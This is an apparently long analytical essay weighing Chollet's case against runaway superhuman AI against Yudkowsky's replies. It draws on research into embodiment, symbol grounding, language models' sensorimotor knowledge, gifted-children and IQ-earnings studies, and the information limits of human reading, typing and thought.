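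A mind might need a body to acquire concepts, to keep thinking once it has them, or only to perform physical tasks such as tying a knot. Physical tasks clearly require some means of acting on the world, so the disagreement is about the first two.

Even if intelligence required a body, the superhuman AI in Chollet's thought experiment would have one. That body would hold the AI to human level only if human senses and hands restricted which ideas a mind can form. Varela, Thompson and Rosch come closest to saying this. But people with much the same eyes and hands as Stone Age hunters have worked out quantum mechanics and the geometry of spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which nobody can see or touch. A human body evidently lets a mind form many more concepts than most people acquire.

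### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment supporting the view that a mind needs a body. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put each pair in a drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness attached to a pivoting beam. The beam carried the other kitten in a small gondola that copied the first one's movements. Both kittens saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

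After about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens stretched out their paws as they approached a surface, blinked when something came towards them and avoided the apparent drop beneath a sheet of glass. The carried kittens did none of these things, although their eyes worked. Varela, Thompson and Rosch took this as evidence that animals learn to see by using sight to guide action.

The carried kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room. That is close to the three days Yudkowsky guessed an AI might need to master a strange body. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens who could not walk around also learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, so part of the original difference may have come from attention.

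The kitten experiment makes a better case for interaction than for having a physical body. Both kittens had bodies, but the carried one's actions did not affect what it saw next. Software can act and learn from the results, as AlphaGo Zero did when it chose moves and learned from the resulting positions. The experiment also tested visually guided movement, not abstract thought.

### People who lack a limb or a sense

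Mirror neurons are cells in a monkey's brain that are active both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches the same action. According to an influential theory about these cells, observers recognise an action by unconsciously imitating it. If people understood actions this way, by drawing on their own experience of performing them, someone born without arms should have trouble understanding what other people do with theirs.

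*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) tested the prediction by comparing eight people born without typical upper limbs with 27 other adults. Participants watched progressively longer clips of an actress miming an action, such as playing the guitar, until they could name it. Those without typical upper limbs needed slightly shorter clips, but the difference was not statistically significant.

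A harder test, which showed an actor only as 12 moving dots at the main joints, gave a different result. The median participant with atypical arms recognised 10 of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 in the other group. For 20 actions that did not depend on the arms, the medians were 18 and 17. When the arm actions appeared in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them. One participant, who was also missing her legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action when they were shown as dots.

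In an earlier study, Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that people could do without motor experience even when the image was poor, but they now think it helps in that case. Experience of using a limb therefore seems unnecessary for understanding what people do with it, though useful when visual information is limited. The group studied was small and varied, and one member had working hands just below her shoulders.

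Research on blindness suggests the same. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The two groups' judgements of visual verbs were indistinguishable. Blind people distinguished brief looks ("peek") from long ones ("stare"), and distinguished words for light by its intensity and whether it comes and goes. A later brain-imaging study, *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, found that the brain region most responsive to verbs responded about equally to words such as "sparkle" in blind and sighted people.

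People can learn more from language than the descriptions it contains. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) found that blind and sighted people agreed substantially about the size, shape and skin texture of animals. The two groups disagreed most about colour, which is the easiest of these for sighted people to put into words. If blind people had mainly memorised what others told them, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. They seem instead to have inferred how animals look from other knowledge, such as what kind of animal a bat is and where it lives.

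Lacking sight does have disadvantages. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, compared the vocabularies of 40 children blind from birth with those of 6,574 sighted children and found that the blind children were about half a year behind on average. *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing* found that blind adults' judgements about what another person could see differed more from one another than sighted adults' did. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* cites several studies that found differences, for instance over colour terms and the idea of transparency.

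Each of these people lacked a limb or a sense but had others. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, but she learned language through her hand. No particular part of the body seems to be necessary for concepts, but having some part might be. Nobody has ever grown up without a body, so these cases don't show that a mind can do without one altogether.

There is more direct evidence about whether a mind needs a body to keep thinking. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, a drug that stops the muscles from responding to the nerves, while a machine breathed for him. Afterwards he reported that his mind had stayed clear throughout, and he described what had happened around him. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient known as J.R., whose brain areas for controlling movement wasted away over three years while he continued to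 recognise actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people. Both men could still sense their surroundings and had decades of bodily experience, so these cases show only that thinking clearly doesn't require movement at the time.

### Grounding without a body

A system that has never had a body faces a more basic difficulty, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Grounding is whatever links symbols to the things they stand for, and in humans the senses provide much of it.

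Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that only a body can provide it. They draw on five established definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's own, and argue that any agent with four properties would satisfy all of them:

- **Motivation** requires the agent to rank some situations above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so it has to come from something outside the symbols, such as human ratings or a score.
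- **Prediction** requires no grounding at all, they argue, because language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns.
- **Understanding causes** requires the agent to act and see what changes. A consistent digital environment allows this as well as a physical one.
- **Learning from experience** requires a way to value results and a way to improve on them, and game-playing programs have both.

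If the four properties together amount to intelligence, and an agent without a body could have all four at once, then intelligence does not require a body. This argument is valid, but it is an open question whether one such agent could have all four to a high degree across many situations. Ma and Narayanan's examples, such as programs that play Go or predict the shapes of proteins, each handle only a narrow task.

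Ma and Narayanan's definitions also make their conclusion easier to reach. They define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world" and an agent as anything that continuously senses and acts in an environment, which can be digital. A follower of Brooks might reply that sensing and acting were always the important part, in which case much of the disagreement is about whether to call a program's inputs and outputs a body. Varela, Thompson and Rosch would object more deeply, because they would not accept that the four properties capture intelligence. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

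The thought experiment also depends on bodies more than it seems to. In it, a language model earns money on the internet by selling code and data services, and a cooperative human transfers the money and passes identity checks for the model. This person contributes no ideas, so the intelligence is still the model's, but people with bodies built the websites and decide what is worth paying for.

Ma and Narayanan expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because it would be hard to build a simulated world that is rich and consistent enough. They add that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects move and behave, though they don't think intelligence requires it. Their claim is therefore only that intelligence without a body is possible, and a critic could accept it and still expect machines without bodies to fall behind in practice.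 So far, though, language models have progressed much faster than robots, probably because human writing supplied much of what a simulated world would have had to provide.

### What language models know about bodily experience

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much bodily knowledge models can take from text. They took people's ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 features and had four models rate the same words. Some features were general, such as how exciting or concrete a word is. Others concerned the senses or movement, such as how strongly people experience a flower through smell or through actions of the torso. The table shows how often the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

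| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, did better than their text-only counterparts mainly on features related to sight. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the models' ratings of how visual a word is had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Images seem to have helped, though they provide far less than a body would, and OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

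These models are now old, and more recent work suggests that part of the gap was easy to close. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of words, then tested how closely it matched people on which pairs of words are similar in bodily terms. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form barely improved its ratings. The model may have learned more about how people rate words than about what it is like to experience the things those words describe.

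Learning from text may not count as learning without a body, because people with bodies wrote the text. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the work of Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a language model learns about bodily experience secondhand, as a blind person learns about light from sighted people. That would explain why models can learn so much from text alone. A machine would still need instruments or experiments to learn something that no human body has ever sensed.

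Language models' associations differ from people's even for abstract concepts such as justice, which have no smell or shape. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) prompted 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words. People tend to mention feelings and situations. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions, and their answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. The best correlation with human answers was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better.

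When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly how strongly a word relates to touch, emotion or morality, the best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better here. So the models have much of the information but, when they answer freely, don't use it as people do. This difference from human thought would limit intelligence only if solving problems required human associations. The same models are very good at many problems, which suggests that these associations often aren't necessary.

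### Mathematics, code and moving objects

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. These results make it hard to argue that a mind must have lived in a body to reason well about abstract matters, although the models learned from the work of people who had. Contests also suit the models because the problems are self-contained and the answers can be checked.

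Physical understanding has developed more unevenly. Researchers can test it by showing a model videos in which objects behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanish behind a screen. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that V-JEPA, a model that had only learned to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos and had never touched anything, told the possible from the impossible 98 per cent of the time on an established test called IntPhys. But when Florian Bordes and colleagues, also at Meta, released a harder version a few months later, most models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

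Newer models may well have narrowed that gap. Even in 2025, the two results together fit Ma and Narayanan's claim that a system can learn some physical intuition by watching, but only inefficiently. A child can test a guess about the world by dropping a spoon repeatedly and watching it fall, while a collection of videos may never happen to include the evidence that would settle that guess.

### How brains adapt to new bodies

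Chollet's octopus example assumes that a brain can't easily take over a body it did not evolve to control. People adapt quickly to modest changes in their bodies. Dani Clode and colleagues (2024) let 596 members of the public try a robotic extra thumb, worn on the hand and controlled with the toes, and 98 per cent moved objects with it within a minute. Carsten Mehring and colleagues (2019) studied two people born with six working fingers on each hand. Their brains controlled the extra finger independently of the others, so the human motor system is not limited to five fingers per hand.

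There are also limits on what a brain can quickly learn to control. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) had monkeys move a cursor on a screen through the activity of about 90 neurons in the motor cortex. These neurons normally fire in certain combinations. When the researchers changed how the neurons' activity moved the cursor, the monkeys learned the new link within hours if the usual combinations still worked, but mostly failed that day if it required unusual ones. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys could learn the harder links too, given several days of gradual practice.

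If human brains work similarly, the motor cortex is more like Yudkowsky's Laplace predictor than his fixed one. Controlling an octopus body would require much larger changes in the brain than controlling a new cursor, and nobody knows how long those changes would take. It might be easier in one respect, because about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms and control much of the detail of movement.

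Brains can also make use of unfamiliar senses. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair, and blind people who sat in it learned to recognise objects from the pattern on their skin. They recognised objects much better when they moved the camera themselves, which again favours Brooks's emphasis on action. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. When they grew up, the ferrets could use that part to see.

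Age makes a difference, however. Mike May lost his sight at three and regained it at 43 through surgery. He could soon see colour and motion, but years later he still had trouble recognising faces and three-dimensional shapes. An engineered mind would not have to lose its flexibility with age, although the weights of most current language models stop changing when training ends. Its designers could also train it beforehand on a human-like body, or on thousands of simulated ones, so that it knew how to use its hands on the first day.

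## Do exceptionally intelligent people achieve proportionally exceptional things?

In step 4, Chollet observes that the people with the highest IQs don't achieve proportionally exceptional things. This is his evidence about better brains in ordinary human surroundings because, unlike the jungle analogy, it concerns people who grew up with schools and books.

Elsewhere in the 2017 essay, he accepts that a person with an IQ of 130 will probably do better in life than one with an IQ of 70. But he thinks this link doesn't hold at higher scores, and he sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to make an impact on their field than someone with an IQ of 130. He mentions the physicist Richard Feynman and the biologist James Watson, whose reported scores were 126 and 124.

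### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score is a rank within a population. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people, rank the results and fit them to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About 1 person in 44 scores 130 or more, and about 1 in 30,000 scores 160 or more.

IQ ranks people against each other, much as the finishing order of a race ranks runners without showing how many seconds separated them. An IQ of 150 therefore doesn't mean that someone is one and a half times as intelligent as the average person. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about 1 person in 76 billion, which is several times the number of people alive today. If an AI outperformed everyone, it would rank first, but its IQ couldn't measure how far ahead it was.

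Attainment has no natural unit either. Someone who earns more than 99 per cent of people might earn four or forty times the average, depending on the country. Most people hold no patents, so a person with two is exceptional. "Proportionally exceptional" attainment is therefore hard to define, let alone find. Researchers can still ask whether more ability goes with more attainment even among the most able people, and how strongly.

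### Children who scored in the top 1 per cent

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to find exceptionally able children and follow them through life. Ordinary school tests could not distinguish between these children, because nearly all of them got nearly everything right. So Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for students four or five years older. The study grew to more than 5,000 people.

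*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports how children who scored highly in mathematics or verbal reasoning had done two decades later. Of those who had scored at least 500 out of 800, roughly the top 1 in 200, 30 per cent had earned a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. Of those who had scored at least 700, roughly the top 1 in 10,000, 50 per cent had. The national rate was about 1 per cent. The higher scorers also earned more and held more patents, and more of them held secure posts at leading universities.

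Those two ranks correspond to IQs of about 139 and 156, so the comparison falls in the range where Chollet expects extra ability to stop mattering. Another group had similar results. Medical Xpress (2016) describes 259 people whom Duke University had identified in childhood as being in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates, 7.5 per cent were tenured professors and 9 per cent held a patent. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that 44 per cent of the original study's highest scorers had doctorates by age 38.

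A further follow-up covered 1,586 participants who had been in the top 1 per cent. Those with the highest mathematics scores later produced more patents and scientific publications than the rest. The difference remained among people with the same level of degree, so longer education does not fully explain it.

Chollet could fairly reply that a doctorate is a much smaller achievement than solving a major outstanding problem, and that 91 per cent of the Duke group held no patent. Ability at the 1 in 10,000 level is also fifty times rarer than at the 1 in 200 level, but the share with doctorates did not double. That share could not have risen fifty-fold, though, because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

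The high scorers may also have had other advantages. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) describes an analysis in which participants who had received more scientific and technical education before university later earned more doctorates and produced more publications and patents, even after the researchers made some allowance for mathematical ability. Lubinski and Benbow stress that exceptional careers in science take unusual commitment as well as talent. However, they also cite research in which students could all learn at the pace they wanted, and those who started ahead typically gained the most. This suggests that good surroundings do not raise everyone to the same level.

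### Does ability ever stop helping?

Chollet's claim resembles psychologists' threshold hypothesis, that beyond some level, more intelligence no longer makes a person more creative. Wai and Brown find little support for it. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and their estimates of where it lies differed, while larger studies mostly found none. Even J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who popularised the idea, could not confirm it. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) also found little support for the hypothesis in data on precocious children.

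In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a threshold beyond which greater ability stops helping or does harm. They combined four long-running studies that tested 48,558 people in the United States and Britain when they were young and later recorded their education, work, health and social lives. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had almost no connection with it, and hardly any of the relationships curved enough to matter in practice. Ability accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, depending on the outcome.

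This evidence is strong for the range in which most people fall but weaker at the extreme. A random sample of this size would contain only about 20 people with IQs above 150. The data on precocious children partly fill that gap, but none of these studies provides much evidence about an IQ of 170. Wai and Brown worked on both the review and the large study, so the two conclusions aren't independent.

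### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

The best evidence for Chollet's view comes from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly every young man. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of about 59,000 men at 18 or 19 with their wages around the age of 40. Higher earners generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern.

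Bol suggested that luck and social background probably play a large part at the top, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023), which also noted that the results cover only men in one country. The Swedish researchers began with earnings and asked how clever the top earners were, whereas Chollet's claim is about what very clever people achieve. A very able mathematician on a professor's salary would hardly show up in the Swedish finding. The army's test also had only nine grades, and the top grade included several people in every hundred, so it could not distinguish an IQ of 130 from one of 160.

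In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023), an economist in Finland, repeated the comparison with similar military data and found no plateau. Among 336,000 men with complete records, average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings scale. Among the top 1 per cent of earners, 29 per cent had the top grade on the test. When he instead compared average earnings across ability levels, they rose at every level, again more steeply at the top.

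Terviö called his paper a very preliminary draft and could not explain why two such similar countries differed. In Finland, the top 1 per cent of earners had an average score at only about the 80th percentile, clearly above average but far below genius. Invention was more closely linked to ability than high earnings were. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7 per cent of the men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who scored below the median.

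### What a modest correlation predicts

These results look less contradictory once we work out what a modest correlation implies. A correlation of 0 means that knowing someone's ability doesn't help to predict an outcome, and 1 means that it predicts the outcome perfectly. Wai and Brown report a correlation of 0.16 between ability and creative achievement, and 0.19 for achievement in science, though mostly from questionnaires in which people described their own achievements. Suppose that for some outcome the correlation *r* is 0.3. If both ability and the outcome follow a bell curve and we measure each in standard deviations from its average, then

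expected outcome = *r* × ability

A person with an IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average in ability, a level reached by about one person in 30,000. If the correlation between ability and outcome is 0.3, their expected outcome is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, better than about 88 per cent of people. They should typically have a good career but not an astonishing one. Expected outcomes are less extreme than ability whenever anything else affects the result, so this gap does not show that ability is useless.

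Individual lives would vary widely around that expectation. About one in ten people with this much ability would be below average in the outcome, but about 3 per cent would be at least 3 standard deviations above average, which is 22 times the rate in the whole population. Ability can therefore make rare success much more likely, even though most of the ablest people would not achieve it.

The same arithmetic explains why people with historic achievements rarely have the highest IQs. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people would score at least 3 standard deviations above average on the outcome, but only about 32 would have an IQ of 160 or more. Roughly one person would be in both groups. Nearly all the high achievers would have IQs below 160, because far more people do.

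However, a correlation doesn't establish cause. Well-off parents may raise both a child's score and later income, in which case a better brain alone would add less to achievement than the formula predicts. On the other hand, errors in measuring ability and achievement make the correlation look weaker than it is.

### Sidis and von Neumann

William James Sidis entered Harvard in 1909 at the age of 11 and soon lectured mathematicians there on four-dimensional geometry. As an adult he avoided publicity, took clerical jobs and wrote a book about collecting streetcar transfers. He died in 1944 at 46. People who doubt that genius brings power often cite him. Some accounts give him an IQ of 250 or more, but no test record supports the figure. IQ scores are based on a person's rank within a population, so a score that high would have no clear meaning.

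The other side cites John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, worked on the mathematics of quantum mechanics and on the atomic bomb, and described the design that most computers still follow. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who answered Chollet's remark about high IQs by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

At a correlation of 0.3, we should expect lives like both von Neumann's and Sidis's among the exceptionally able. People also remember these two because of how their lives turned out, and we can't know how either would have fared with a different brain. Von Neumann had a rich father who paid for tutors, and he worked just as quantum mechanics and electronic computers were taking shape. Sidis had famous and demanding parents, and newspapers followed him from childhood. Feynman's IQ score of 126 is no better as evidence, since it came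 from a school test and he later won the leading American mathematics contest for undergraduates.

Lists of great achievers have a similar weakness. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* (Wai and Lovett, 2021) cites an estimate that the discoveries of about 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives. This suggests that individuals can solve major problems, but the estimate gives each scientist full credit for discoveries that others might have made a few years later. We also can't tell from such a list how many equally able people discovered nothing.

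### Beyond the human range

All this evidence comes from people, but Chollet wants to draw a conclusion about a mind better than any person's. If someone measured how much water expands between 20 and 80°C and used the result to predict its volume at 150°C, the prediction would be badly wrong because the water would have turned to steam. They couldn't have foreseen this from the measurements alone. Similarly, the benefits of intelligence might level off above the human range, or they might rise sharply if a better mind could solve kinds of problems that people can't.

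Extending the line beyond the human range doesn't lead to Chollet's answer. At a correlation of 0.3, a mind 20 standard deviations above average in ability would have an expected outcome 6 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a billion reaches. This calculation is unreliable because nobody knows what 20 standard deviations of ability would mean. But outcomes improve with ability throughout the human range, and that gives no reason to expect the improvement to stop at the level of a smart person.

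Yudkowsky puts a related point in terms of probability. Let *E* be the observation that von Neumann was as impressive as he was and no more so, and let *H* be the hypothesis that a vastly better mind could do vastly more. The observation counts against *H* only to the extent that this ratio is below 1:

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

Yudkowsky can easily imagine a world in which a brain a hundred times larger and a million times faster achieves a great deal, while von Neumann is exactly as we knew him. If so, the ratio is close to 1 and we learn almost nothing from the observation. This seems right for a mind that different, but less convincing for one only slightly better than von Neumann's, because what people near the top of the human range achieve is some guide to what slightly better minds could achieve.

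### Do all humans have nearly the same brain?

Yudkowsky also argues that people differ too little for their differences to show the limits of intelligence. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genetic parts working together, and half the population carries each part. Only (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 person in 1,000, would have all ten. Each part would rarely help the people who carried it, so natural selection would do little to spread it. A complex ability can therefore evolve only when nearly everyone already has most of its parts. Einstein's brain could have worked better than his neighbours' brains, but it could not have had a complex new ability that theirs lacked.

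The genetics is sound, and eyes and hearts follow the same rule. But the rule doesn't show that the remaining differences are unimportant. Thousands of common genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and nobody carries nearly all the favourable ones. Breeders have concentrated many small genetic differences of this kind to produce meat chickens that weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as 1950s breeds did. The smartest person alive may therefore be far below the limit of even the human design, which changes Yudkowsky's reasoning but strengthens his conclusion.

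The brain's energy needs also help explain why human brains stay within a narrow range of sizes. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Our ancestors could not have found enough food to support a much larger brain, but the designers of a machine need not work within that limit.

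In Chollet's favour, the article also reports that the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks it very likely that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns, partly because larger brains have more trouble connecting their parts. Communication already takes four-fifths of the energy that the human cortex uses. Chollet makes a similar argument about coordination. Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He infers from the growth of human brains over the last few million years that each addition brought increasing benefits. He may be right, but some of the benefit could have come from having more and more worth learning from other people.

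### Chimpanzees, humans and accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky's other main reply to step 4 is that the best human may be as poor a guide to AI as the best chimpanzee was to humans. This works as an objection to Chollet's rule, whatever made humans successful. It also suggests the stronger claim that a better mind would surpass humans as humans surpassed chimpanzees. That claim depends on whether individual intelligence caused the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

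Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, doubts that individual intelligence gave humanity its power. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. ("X-risk" means the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) Alice may struggle all day to fetch water, whereas Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from discoveries that others made and passed on, and from systems that let millions of people cooperate. Grace concludes that having the intelligence of one human would not give an AI the power of humanity.

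She also doubts that intelligence brings huge advantages within a single society, because today's geniuses live much like everyone else. This is nearly the same claim as Chollet's step 4, and the evidence on gifted children applies equally to both. Gifted children may grow up to live ordinary daily lives, but they are far more likely than other people to add to the knowledge that everyone inherits.

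Several people, including Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, replied to Grace's essay. The most direct answer on this point is that an AI can also inherit accumulated knowledge, as language models already do. The AI in Chollet's thought experiment is therefore in Bob's position but with a much better mind, and comparing Alice with Bob does not show how much that mind would add.

Another answer is that culture itself depends on brains. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn some skills from one another, such as cracking nuts with stones, but their knowledge hardly builds up over generations. Gua, the chimpanzee who grew up in a human home, could not use most of what surrounded her. Perhaps a fairly small improvement in learning and communication let humans begin to accumulate knowledge. If so, a small change in minds had enormous effects because a great many people built up knowledge over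 many thousands of years. A single AI in a single body might not have its effects multiplied in this way unless it taught others or left them its results.

Yudkowsky gives an example of one person beating a crowd. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum with help from four strong young players. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently because they can only exchange ideas through slow speech and writing. The example shows that a larger group can't always make up for less ability, though Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players and the crowd discussed its plans in public. Chess also differs from building a rocket because one person can do all the work.

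### Slightly and vastly superhuman minds

Step 4 gives Chollet some support if the AI is only slightly better than the best people. Among humans, even a much higher rank only improves the chance of exceptional work. An AI slightly more intelligent than von Neumann, with one body and an ordinary job, might become an outstanding scientist and solve a few important problems, or it might choose the wrong problem and solve none.

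But even a slightly superhuman AI, as defined here, would differ from a person with a very high IQ because it would outperform the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Von Neumann was not also the best novelist, negotiator and surgeon of his time, and no human life shows what happens when one mind combines all these abilities. Choice also explains part of the gap between talent and achievement. Sidis wanted a quiet life, and many gifted people choose family or an easier job over working on the hardest problems. An AI that worked steadily on whatever its developers gave it would not lose potential in that way.

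The record of gifted people gives almost no support to Chollet's conclusion when it is applied to a vastly superhuman mind. No one has ever had such a mind, and within the human range there is no reliable sign that achievement stops rising with intelligence. Chollet would need to identify a limit that applies however good the mind is, such as how fast one pair of hands can work or how long an experiment takes.

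## How much could a superhuman mind do through one human body?

Chollet's thought experiment brings to mind a brilliant intellect slowed by its hands. Researchers have measured how fast people read, type and talk, so we can roughly estimate how much the body would limit it. But the result also depends on what kind of brain the body contains.

### Living tissue or a mind that borrows a body

A superhuman brain made of living tissue couldn't be enormously faster than ours, because a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second and even the quickest nerve fibres carry it at only about 100 metres per second. Energy use and heat would also limit its speed. The human brain uses about 20 watts. If each operation took as much energy as it does now, a brain working ten times as fast would need 200 watts, or more than 4,000 kilocalories of food a day for the brain alone. At a thousand times the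 speed, it would need 20 kilowatts, and without extra cooling it would warm by about four degrees Celsius every second.

The speed of brain tissue may also depend on the body it controls. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles could be the reason. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar windows of time. A superhuman brain made of tissue could still remember more, make fewer mistakes and notice connections that people miss, but it could not think a million times faster.

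Alternatively, the mind might run on whatever hardware suits it and use a human body only to sense and act. This version is a harder test of Chollet's claim, because the body is the only remaining human limit.

### How fast people read, type and talk

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. The fastest confirmed reading with comprehension is about 800 words per minute, according to the Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*. Readers reached that speed in a laboratory where the words appeared one after another in the same place, so their eyes didn't have to move.

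Typing is slower. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) collected data from 168,000 volunteers for *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*. The volunteers averaged 52 words per minute, according to Discover's *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up to Their Parents’ Keyboard Typing Speeds*. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words per minute.

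| | Typical speed (words per minute) | High speed (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 238 | about 800 |
| Listening | 160 (recommended for instructional talks) | about 275 |
| Typing | 52 | 120 or more |

Even the fast speeds are only two to four times the typical ones. If a superhuman mind in a human body could do no better than the fastest people, it would have only a small advantage over an ordinary office worker in how much it could read and write.

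### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. How hard a typist hits a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. An expert typist enters about 10 characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

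Slow fingers don't seem to explain this, because people are no faster when they hardly need their hands. In one sport, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder took 12.78 seconds in total, including about 5.5 seconds of study. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in 18 bits per second. If hands were the bottleneck, people could take in information much faster than they can act on it, and in these tests they can't.

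Some estimates for language are higher. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The rate stays similar because faster languages carry less information per syllable, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. That estimate is for the sounds of speech, while Bergey and DeDeo estimate about 13 bits per second at the level of words, a figure cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025).

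The main criticism, from Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, is that the low limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of the body, which may handle far more information. Case Western Reserve University (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle roughly estimates that describing a person's changing posture would take 465 bits per second. Angle runs a brain implant company, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

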